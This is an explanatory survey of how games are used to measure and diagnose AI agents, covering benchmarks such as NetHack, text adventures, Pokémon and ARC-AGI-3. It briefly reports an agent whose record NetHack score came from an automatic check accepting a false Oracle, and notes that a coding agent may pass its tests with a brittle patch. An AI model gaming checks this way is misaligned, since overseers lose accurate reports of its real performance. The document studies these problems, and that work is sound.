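# Game environments for evaluating AI agents: measuring performance and diagnosing failure

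## Static tests, game environments, and the difference between measuring and diagnosing

A game environment for evaluating AI agents is a game that researchers use as a test. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions one after another to pursue a goal. Today it is usually a large language model with a *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. The *environment* is the program that stores the game's state, accepts each action and returns what the agent observes next. Because every action changes what comes after it, a game can test abilities that a list of exam questions mostly does not, such as exploring, learning rules along the way and recovering from a mistake.

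Researchers use these tests to measure agents, giving each one a score so that they can rank the agents or track them over time. They also use the tests to diagnose failures, which means understanding the cause well enough to predict what would fix it. A game can rank agents well even if researchers don't know why the weaker ones lose.

### From chess to language-model agents

Games are well suited to evaluating AI agents because they combine clear rules, goals and feedback with a real demand for planning and learning, according to *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), whose examples go back to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess. Chess and Go were nicknamed "the *Drosophila* of AI", after the fruit fly used in genetics, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists milestone programs including Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at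 Go and AlphaStar at StarCraft. Researchers could use Atari console games to test one learning method on dozens of games, and in 2020 Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 of them. *Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Pac-Man agent, points out that high scores do not establish that an agent reliably finishes levels or copes with a maze it has never seen. Ying and colleagues object more broadly that such systems practise for millions or billions of steps in one fixed environment, so their scores mostly reflect that practice rather than quick adaptation.

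NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new dungeon for each game, which makes rote play harder. Its results can still mislead testers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent reached a record 40% success rate at finding the Oracle, a character in the game, after the agent's character began to hallucinate and the automatic check accepted a false Oracle as the real one. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models in six game environments and found that all of them were very far from solving NetHack. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) added 25 text adventures from the 1980s, some of which can take a person more than 30 hours. Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, using a harness it had written itself. Kenny, who ran the attempts and described them in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), could find no earlier recorded win by a language-model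 agent. Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026) reports that frontier models also went within months from barely beating that card game to winning more than 90% of runs at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

### One turn of play

A turn begins when the environment sends an observation. This may be a screenshot, a passage of text or, in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The harness turns the observation into a prompt, perhaps adding notes from earlier turns and a list of legal moves, and sends it to the model. The harness then extracts an action from the model's text response and passes it to the environment, which updates its state according to the game's rules and sends the next observation.

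The log of an agent's observations and actions is called a *trajectory*. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as z = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Testers often also save the outcome and any reasoning the model wrote down.

Any of these steps can fail. The harness may shrink the screenshot until two symbols look alike, or drop an important note. The model may misread a clear picture, or read it correctly and choose a bad move. The harness may also extract the wrong move from a sensible reply. All of these errors can lead to the same lost game, so the score measures the model and harness together.

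### The decision process underneath

Many games fit a mathematical template called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the player does not see the full state of the game, as in a card game with hidden hands. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the game got there. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

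- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The example is a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. The goal is a star in cell 3. The player sees the star only when standing on it, and the other three cells look identical. The player can go EAST or WEST. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move into an end wall leaves the player where it was. The player starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each cell, is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

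Suppose the player goes EAST and sees no star. Before taking the missing star into account, the chances of having ended up in cells 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The missing star rules out cell 3, and dividing the other three by their sum gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second EAST, still with no star, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The player is now probably against the east wall and should turn round. The three empty cells look the same on the screen, so only the record of two moves east without a star supports that choice.

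The general rule for the update is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the chance that the move led to s′, the factor O weights it by how well the observation fits, and the division makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues split a player into a *state estimator*, which updates the belief, and a *policy*, which picks an action given the belief. They don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. For example, a player who chooses EAST and finds no star still learns something from the move.

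A language-model agent seldom computes such probabilities. It relies instead on the conversation so far and any notes the harness keeps. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the work of their Pac-Man agent into three steps, each of which can fail while the other two work. Perception turns the current observation into a reading of the board, zₜ = V(oₜ). Memory combines the previous record with the new reading and any feedback eₜ from the last move, mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, zₜ, eₜ). Decision picks the action, aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Cₜ), where Cₜ contains any candidate routes the harness suggests.

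### What makes a test interactive

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song et al., 2026) describes any evaluation as a map E: X → Y. X is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, Y is the range of possible judgments, such as a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, or a diagnostic report, and E is the procedure for getting from the evidence to a judgment. In a *static benchmark*, X consists of answers to a fixed set of questions, and the model's answers don't affect what it is asked next. E can often be as simple as comparing each answer with a reference.

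In an *interactive benchmark*, X includes trajectories, and Xuan and colleagues set conditions on how those trajectories arise. The system has to operate in a loop with tools, an environment, users or other agents. What it encounters next has to depend at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence has to matter for the judgment.

These conditions exclude several things that look interactive. Suppose a tester shows a model ten screens from the corridor in a fixed order and asks for a move after each. The test is still static, because the fourth screen is the same whether the model answered EAST or WEST to the third. Tool use does not necessarily make a test interactive either. If a model runs a path-finding script before it answers, but the call changes neither the state of the game nor the evidence that reaches the evaluator, the call is just hidden computation. A very short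 task with a tool can still qualify if the tool's result changes what follows. Written-out reasoning does not make a test interactive, however long it runs or however often the model corrects itself, because nothing outside the model responds to it. An evaluator may still accept that reasoning as evidence.

The first two editions of the ARC puzzle series tested static reasoning by showing example grids and requiring an answer. The third edition is interactive, which the organisers' report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents as the first major change of format since 2019.

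Collecting trajectories changes X, but it need not change E. Xuan and colleagues surveyed existing interactive benchmarks and found that they concentrated on task success, with few judging whether an agent could recover from its errors. Many benchmarks record an entire game but reduce it to the final outcome, which is enough to estimate how often an agent wins but discards most of the evidence needed to explain a loss.

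### Two agents with the same score

A modified version of the corridor shows how much a score can leave out. In this version, every move succeeds, and the player has a third action, STOP. The player wins by stopping on the star within six actions. The star is red, blue or yellow with equal probability, and the player again starts in cell 1, 2 or 4. A competent player goes EAST up to twice, stopping if a star appears. If none appears, it goes WEST once and stops there. This strategy takes at most four actions.

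Suppose two flawed agents play this game. The forgetful agent reads every screen correctly but keeps no record of earlier turns. When it sees a star it stops, and when it sees an empty cell it goes EAST. From cell 4 it pushes against the wall until its actions run out. The misreading agent remembers every move, but it mistakes a yellow star for an empty cell, so it walks over the star and keeps searching.

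| Start | Red star | Blue star | Yellow star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | both win | both win | misreading agent loses |
| Cell 2 | both win | both win | misreading agent loses |
| Cell 4 | forgetful agent loses | forgetful agent loses | both lose |

Each agent loses three of the nine equally likely games, so each scores 67%. The score is accurate, but a developer who has only the score cannot tell whether to work on the agent's vision or its memory.

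A tester can tell the two agents apart by which games they lose. One loses whenever it starts in cell 4, and the other loses whenever the star is yellow. Seeing this takes several games, since both agents lose when they start in cell 4 and the star is yellow. The trajectories also help, because only the misreading agent steps onto the star and off again.

A third, stubborn agent reads and remembers perfectly but follows a bad rule, which is to keep going EAST until a star appears. It makes the same moves as the forgetful agent in all nine games, so recording more moves in this corridor won't tell them apart. Printing the list of past moves on the screen might, because an agent whose only defect is memory should then turn round at the wall, while the stubborn agent should keep walking into it.

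A diagnosis therefore has to set out the possible causes, produce evidence that distinguishes between them, and predict what change would fix the failure. The prediction matters because rival explanations can fit the existing evidence equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where two explanations of how a model handles gender both held up when tested again. A developer could decide which one to act on only by comparing their predictions for unfamiliar data.

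Naming the type of an error does not identify its cause. *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, defines a perception error as extracting, interpreting or monitoring visual information incorrectly. It defines a memory error as failing to retain, recall or update earlier information, so that the agent contradicts its own history or repeats finished work. These definitions are usable, but the same scheme files repetitive action loops under reasoning and planning. An annotator who watched an agent go EAST six times in a row could defend calling it either a memory error or a reasoning and planning error. The loop is a symptom, whereas a *failure mode*, in the sense useful for repair, is a recurring way of failing that has a common cause.

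Real agents' failures can also combine these causes. In one of Wang and colleagues' Pac-Man games, the agent's map reader placed Pac-Man one cell off, inside a wall. The memory update treated any cell Pac-Man occupied as open floor, so it rewrote the wall as floor. The next reading was correct, but the false floor stayed in memory, where it could mislead later route planning. Although the error started in perception, Wang and colleagues suggest changing the memory to store walls separately from moving characters. This is a single case, with an unexplained glitch in the same scene, and they do not claim to know how often it happens or whether it makes the agent lose games.

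Even "it forgot" can describe several faults. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that never wrote a fact down, one that wrote it down but failed to retrieve it, and one that retrieved it but failed to use it. A larger notebook would not help in the last case.

Huang and colleagues explain each failure by specifying four things: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurs, the condition that triggers it, and the action that would correct it. They then build new tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings, and rerun the same agent to see whether the error returns. For the forgetful agent, the trigger would be starting east of the star, and the agent should lose again in a longer corridor with different pictures. That result would be evidence against a cause peculiar to the original corridor, but it would not show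 that memory was the cause, because the stubborn agent would also lose in the longer corridor.

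## Deciding whether the question needs an interactive test

A game takes more work to run than a list of questions, and its results are harder to repeat, so a tester should first decide whether the question they want to answer needs one. Xuan and colleagues say this depends on whether interaction is part of the ability the tester wants to make a claim about. There are five common reasons to think it is: the agent has to look for information, an early mistake affects later steps, feedback gives the agent a chance to recover, the agent can learn during the attempt, and a final answer doesn't show how the agent reached it.

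### Looking for information

An exam question usually contains the facts that the examinee needs, whereas a player often has to find them. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to find missing facts with short, odd stories that have a hidden explanation. In one, a rude schoolboy knocks a man down and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the boy had asked which class the man was in, and the man, who was nearly 30, was pleased to pass for a pupil. The model has 20 rounds, and in each it either asks a yes/no question or proposes an explanation. A second model, the judge, knows the explanation and answers "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant" to questions and "correct" or "incorrect" to proposals.

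Six models had to explain 46 such stories. None solved any when they had to answer immediately. When they could ask questions, Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. Yue and colleagues had picked stories that leave the explanation open, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. The effect of extra rounds is more informative. Going from 5 rounds to 20 raised Gemini-3-flash from 17.4% to 30.4%, while Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max gained little. We still can't tell from the score whether the weaker models asked poor questions or drew poor conclusions from the answers.

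A static test could measure the second of these skills by showing every model the same questions and answers and asking for the explanation. It could also ask for the best next question. But it could not test a model over 20 questions of its own, because each answer depends on what the model asked.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step completes 100 steps in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes them in 90%. On a list of single-step questions, the two agents' scores would differ by less than one percentage point, which a tester could easily miss.

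Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Long, interactive tests are worth running because the assumptions behind this arithmetic may fail. The formula is often used to argue for such tests, but if it were exact, a tester could measure p on many quick single-step tests and calculate the rest. The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but repairs half of those errors before they do any harm would complete 100 steps about 61% of the time instead of 37%.

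Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant across turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and the model adds the matching number to a running total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the task tests only *execution*, or carrying out the plan. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

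Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. But their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. Each error therefore makes the next more likely, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*.

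Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so a tester should not assume that a current agent shows self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also looked through annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They note that judging which steps were correct is subjective in those tasks.

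Other data seem to suggest the opposite, that agents fail less as a task goes on. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time should be about 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that it was four to six times as long. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

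*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports this change of mind but objects that results from a mixture of tasks cannot show whether an agent gets better or worse during a task. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step in half of its games and a 1% chance in the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has lost most of the hard games, and the average among the games still running is about 2.2%, although neither kind of game has become easier. To measure how an agent's failure rate changes during a game, a tester has to run the same game many times.

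### Recovering and learning during the attempt

A model's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to how well it recovers from mistakes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models that had to correct their own errors without outside help. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because those that remained were deeper. It still finished with far fewer errors.

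In a game, a mistake can also change the state of the environment and leave the agent with a misleading record of events. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of the environment's state and the agent's record as the agent works, so that it can go back to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long tasks. Some of the gain may come from having a second try, so the result does not show how much harm the original mistakes did.

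Yue and colleagues tried to measure how much feedback helps models solve 52 hard mathematics problems. Each model could submit intermediate claims to a judge, which had a worked solution and reported whether each claim was true. The best model, Grok-4.1-fast, solved 76.9% of the problems this way. Yue and colleagues also tested each model without the judge, allowing enough independent attempts to use roughly the same number of tokens, from one for Grok-4.1-fast to eight for Qwen3-max. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower without the judge, and they conclude that repeated attempts can underestimate a model's ability.

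The comparison is not quite fair, because the judge's answers give the model information it doesn't get in the independent attempts. In one problem, the model must work out which lists of numbers a certain procedure can turn into all zeros. In the published example, it guesses that a list must contain either a zero or a pair of opposite numbers, which is the key step of the solution, and the judge confirms the guess. Giving another model the same questions and answers as a fixed list would help show how much of the gain came from choosing good questions.

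An interactive test is easier to justify when the agent has to learn as it plays. The Center for AI Safety chose text adventures partly because players have to learn them by trial and error. It ran each model on each game for up to 500 steps, once with the official hints and once without. Comparing the two runs helps to distinguish working out what to do from doing it. The prompt included the full history of the game, yet models still acted as if they had picked up objects when they had not. In *Wishbringer*, most models could not get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the moves in their history.

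Playing the game revealed this failure, but a static question could help explain it. The tester could give the model the record of the climb and ask for the way down. A model that answers correctly can reverse a route, so the tester would have to look for another cause, such as a failure to consult the history during play. A fixed record can also test whether a model can infer a rule from someone else's experiments, but only an interactive test can show whether the model would have thought of those experiments itself.

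A weaker reason to use an interactive test is that a final answer does not show the process. A static test can require the model to show its working, and an interactive test that scores only the result also misses the process. Interaction matters when the process consists of actions with consequences. For example, Xuan and colleagues write that a coding agent shows less competence if it passes its tests with a brittle patch than if it finds the fault and recovers when a test fails.

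### Knowing what to do and doing it

Another reason to watch a model act is that it may know the right answer and not use it. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. In *BALROG*, GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Models also walked out of the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, although they showed in a separate conversation that they knew this.

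These examples date from 2024, and a newer model has since won NetHack. They also don't establish the cause. A question about rotten food draws attention to the danger, but a player has to notice it among everything else on the screen. The models may have known about the danger but not recalled it while playing.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by recording the knowledge and the action in the same response. They used a *bandit* problem, in which the player repeatedly chooses among buttons with different average rewards. The player doesn't know these averages and has to try the buttons to find the best one. A standard algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has seldom tried.

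In the experiment, Gemma2 27B was asked to write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them in 64 problems of 50 steps each. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

In a further experiment, the agent began by trying every button once, and Gemma2 27B then did almost as well as the UCB algorithm. The model could evidently act on what it had seen, and its main weakness was that it tried too few new buttons. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes instead that knowing-doing gaps arise because models have difficulty choosing at random, even when they identify that as the right thing to do. That probably doesn't explain this result, since UCB needs randomness only to break ties.

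Smaller models may fail at an earlier stage. When *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a three-button version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model identified the best button in only 13.7% of steps. If a model can state the right method but not follow it, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests having it write the method as a program for a computer to run.

Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) looked for the gap in four newer models, which managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers could disrupt the business, and the models had to infer them from unreliable weekly reports. Each week, the model wrote an assessment of the situation and placed an order. Each model identified between 84% and 88% of the disruptions, usually within a week.

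Their spending varied much more. Deb and Krishnan define a skill score,

skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref),

where C_agent is the model's total cost. C_base is the cost of a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. C_ref is the cost of a reference program that sees the same reports as the model and calculates the probability of each hidden problem. A score of 0 therefore matches the simple rule, and a score of 1 matches the reference program.

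| Model | Disruptions named | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

Two of the models did worse than a rule that ignores the warnings. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure but then bought so much protection that it was still paying for it after the canal had reopened. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little, and in 87% of the scenarios with a freight price spike, it never used its option to lock in a rate.

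The gap therefore persisted in models from mid-2026, at least on this task, but its size is uncertain. The reference program is given the true probabilities that disruptions will start and stop, while the models get only a description in words, so missing knowledge may explain some of the shortfall. The detection figures leave out false alarms, and each model played each of the 50 scenarios only once. The models also ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem than when they had missed it. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, since the worst problems are the easiest to notice and the hardest to handle.

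Testers can sometimes find a gap between a model's reasoning and its decisions without using a game. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports one on fixed questions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it.

### What static tests do well

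Static tests cost little to run, so a tester can ask many questions and cover many topics. A score of 30% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 46 puzzles, but about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions. Results from long games can remain noisy even after a lot of play. In the poker part of *Interactive Benchmarks*, the top three models won an average of 31.8, 27.9 and 22.2 chips per hand over 5,000 hands. The standard deviations across the ten tables ranged from 42 to 71 chips, so the order of the three could easily be due to luck.

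A static test is also easier to repeat exactly. Interactive results can depend heavily on the set-up. In another task from Yue and colleagues, the model builds a web page from an incomplete description and asks a yes/no question about the intended page after each version. Twenty rounds raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.19 to 57.12. Replacing the model that wrote the descriptions and judged the pages lowered the score from 57.22 to 31.28. In their last task, a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini beat both simple fixed strategies, and the models' ranking changed with the expected length of a match.

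Careful design can make interactive tests more repeatable. Deb and Krishnan generate all the disruptions before play begins, so every model faces the same ones regardless of what it orders. Answers can also leak in games, since a model may have read a guide to a well-known game during training.

Static tests can also diagnose failures if they use pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing all the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off, scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. If a model can recognise answers it left off its list, a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why it left them off.

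Schmied and colleagues used a similar method to study repetition. They wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then asked models for the next choice. With many repetitions, Gemma2 2B picked the repeated button 96% of the time, and Gemma2 27B picked it 14% of the time.

Paired tasks are just as useful for testing agents that take actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks where it should act and 43.6% of those where it should hold back. Its average alone, about 68%, would have hidden a strong tendency to act when it shouldn't.

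### Choosing a format

A tester can diagnose a failure with or without interaction, by building a comparison that separates the possible causes. The dictionary task runs for many turns, but it is not interactive under Xuan and colleagues' definition, because the model's answers do not change which word comes next. The experimenters still identified a cause of failure by changing the history and keeping the rest of the task fixed. Interaction alone is not enough, since a tester cannot tell the forgetful agent from the stubborn one by watching them play the corridor game.

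A static test is enough if the question can be answered by showing every agent the same recorded observations, regardless of what it does, and it will usually give a more precise answer for the same money. The test has to be interactive if the question is about what the agent chooses to find out, which situations it gets itself into, or whether it can get out of them. It often makes sense to use both, by letting the agent play and then turning the moment when it went wrong into a static test question.

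A static test is the better choice, for example, for finding out whether a model can work out its position in the corridor from a list of past moves. The tester can write several hundred such lists, ask the model for the most likely cell each time, and compare its answers with the calculated probabilities.

Suppose instead that the tester wants to know whether an agent can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game and win within 200 actions. The agent then has to play the game itself, because choosing what to try is part of what the tester wants to measure, and a recorded game would already contain someone else's choices.

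## Choosing or building the games

To test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game, a tester needs a game that the model's training data doesn't cover. A model that has memorized a published guide can skip the exploration the tester wants to measure. Games also differ in how many skills they require at once and how much work they take to make.

| Type of game | Prior knowledge that helps | Skills that come mixed together | Cost of making it |
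|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known games | Guides, maps and walkthroughs | Reading the screen or text, memory, long-range planning | Little, apart from connecting the game to a model |
| Popular games rebuilt for testing | Habits of the genre, sometimes the original game | Different in each game, often including timing | About half an hour per game with AI help |
| New handmade games | Basic ideas about objects, space and motion | Exploring, working out rules and goals, planning | A team of developers and hundreds of human testers |
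| Procedurally generated worlds | The rules, but not the layout | Whatever the generator's settings demand | One generator, then almost nothing per game |
| Games against opponents | Standard strategy | Playing well and reading the opponent | Little to make, but many matches to run |

### Well-known games

In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards block the way into a city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store. A new player has to discover this, but GPT-5 could explain it without playing. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured such knowledge by asking models 100 questions about each of four Pokémon games: the official releases Red and Crystal, and the fan-made Brown and Prism, which have little documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 91% of the questions about Red correctly and 13% of those about Brown. Claude Opus 5 answered 91%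 and 5% correctly.

The same researchers then had an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash play the games. On the first screen of Red, it planned to walk out of town to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak, a character it had not yet met. Within 100 rounds it had obtained its first Pokémon, beaten a rival and reached the next city. In Brown, the agent never left the starting town.

Ashok and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge. That is probably a large part of it, but in Brown the player also has to walk to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon, whereas in Red the professor's laboratory is in the starting town. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the agent a written guide to Brown. If the agent lacked only knowledge, it should be able to get out of town with the guide.

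Old text adventures have the same weakness. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tested chatbots on the well-known *Zork I*, acknowledges that walkthroughs may be in their training data. The Center for AI Safety's TextQuests also includes *Zork I*. In its runs with hints, the model receives official hint booklets from the games' publisher, Infocom, which offer graded and often cryptic clues instead of a full solution. In 2025, the hints raised GPT-5's progress from 37.8% to 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 33.9% to 68.0%. A model that could recall complete solutions should have gained much less, although these models may still have remembered parts of the games.

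The Center for AI Safety also had to adapt the games. Its version saves the game after every step, so an agent that dies or gets stuck can return to any earlier point, as human players do with saved games. The games' own points often reward exploration or replaying and are a poor guide to progress through the story, so the Center replaced them with checkpoints, which are the puzzles and events a player has to get through to finish. An agent's progress in a game is the largest share of checkpoints it reaches at any time, and its overall result is the average across the 25 games.

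A game can be expensive for an agent to play even if the game itself is cheap. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), one game of NetHack cost $50.41 on average when GPT-5 chose every basic move, and $6.44 when it could call longer routines written in code. Because of the cost, GPT-5 played only 32 games with each set of actions, half as many as the other models.

Testers can check a model's knowledge of a game, but it is harder to tell whether that knowledge affected its play. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared models' output with fans' transcripts of *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game, and found that models whose text was closer to the transcripts also played better. Stronger models may both remember more and reason better, so this doesn't prove that memory improved their play. *FlashAdventure* (2025) found signs of prior knowledge in 3 of GPT-4o's 10 answers about a set of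 adventure games and in none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, yet Claude played better. In one case, GPT-4o had specific knowledge of a game but failed to carry out the matching action.

### Rebuilt and generated games

Rebuilding popular games can keep what makes them interesting without using the exact games that the guides describe. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started with about 7,500 games from the charts of Apple's App Store and the computer game shop Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked the 100 that people can play within a few minutes, that produce a numerical score and that need little specialist knowledge.

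Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new JavaScript version of each game from a description of the original. A language model also wrote scripts that simulated play, and it fixed the bugs they exposed. A person then played the result and typed complaints, which the model turned into changes. This took an average of 4.7 rounds of about two minutes each. The whole process took about 30 minutes per game, or roughly 50 hours for all 100. People can use the same tool to invent variants with new rules.

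People rated the rebuilt games' mechanics 85.6 points for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. This supports the claim that the collection represents games people choose to play, but it also means that a model may recognise a copy and apply what it has read about the original, a problem that variants help with. A larger limitation is that most of the games are casual and quick to learn, and Ying, Truong and colleagues say the collection needs more games that demand long-range planning and complicated social reasoning.

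Procedural generation takes even less work. A tester writes one program that builds a new world from fixed rules each time it runs. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated cooking games in which the player follows a recipe. The games range in difficulty from one room and one ingredient to 12 rooms and three ingredients. The best models of 2025 scored up to 100% on these games but no more than 13.4% on 54 text adventures written by people.

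Length accounts for part of that gap. A known solution takes about 14 moves on average in the cooking games and 87 in the human-written ones. Every run stopped after 100 moves, by which point even a player following the solutions would have earned only 57% of the points in the human-written games. But the 13.4% score is far below 57%, so the models must have had other difficulties too.

Generating a new layout for a kitchen or a NetHack dungeon leaves the game's rules unchanged, so knowledge of the game still helps. A NetHack player can't learn from a guide where the stairs are, but can learn not to eat rotten food. Ying and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on novel games that a test of adaptation has to change the rules, objects or goals as well as the layout. They also point out that a game becomes less novel as AI systems gain experience with it. A benchmark for adaptation therefore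 needs a steady supply of new games, and people have to check that those games are still learnable.

### Games against opponents

Most game tests have a fixed difficulty, so they stop distinguishing between the best models once several of them can win. Competition avoids this problem because the opponents improve too. In 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched Game Arena, where models play each other. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model plays every other model more than a hundred times. That means at least 2,800 matches for eight models (28 pairs) and at least 19,000 for 20 models (190 pairs).

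Game Arena began with chess, where both players see the whole board. Its organisers added poker and Werewolf because people rarely have complete information when they make decisions outside games, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). In poker, a model has to estimate hidden cards and manage risk. In Werewolf, players talk to each other while the villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. A model plays both roles in different games, so it has to both deceive and detect deception.

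Prior knowledge helps in all three games because they are old and well documented. In chess, Gemini 3's written reasoning used standard ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. Using this knowledge is reasonable in a test of how well a model plays chess, but such a test is little help in judging how the model would learn a new game.

A ranking of this kind is relative to the other players, so a model can fall in the table without getting worse. Every model in the table may also be weak, and Google says that specialised chess programs would beat all of them. Opponents also make failures harder to explain. A model that loses at Werewolf may have reasoned badly, argued unconvincingly or had poor teammates, and the next game will put it in a different situation. To diagnose the loss, a tester would have to replay the same position against the same opponents.

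### How the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists entirely of new games made by people. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it hired eleven game developers. They began with Unity, a widely used set of tools for making games, but found it too slow and wrote their own engine in Python. Every game began as a half-page description that the whole team criticised. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to play, and if it worked, people from outside the team tested it. Games that the outsiders couldn't finish went back for changes.

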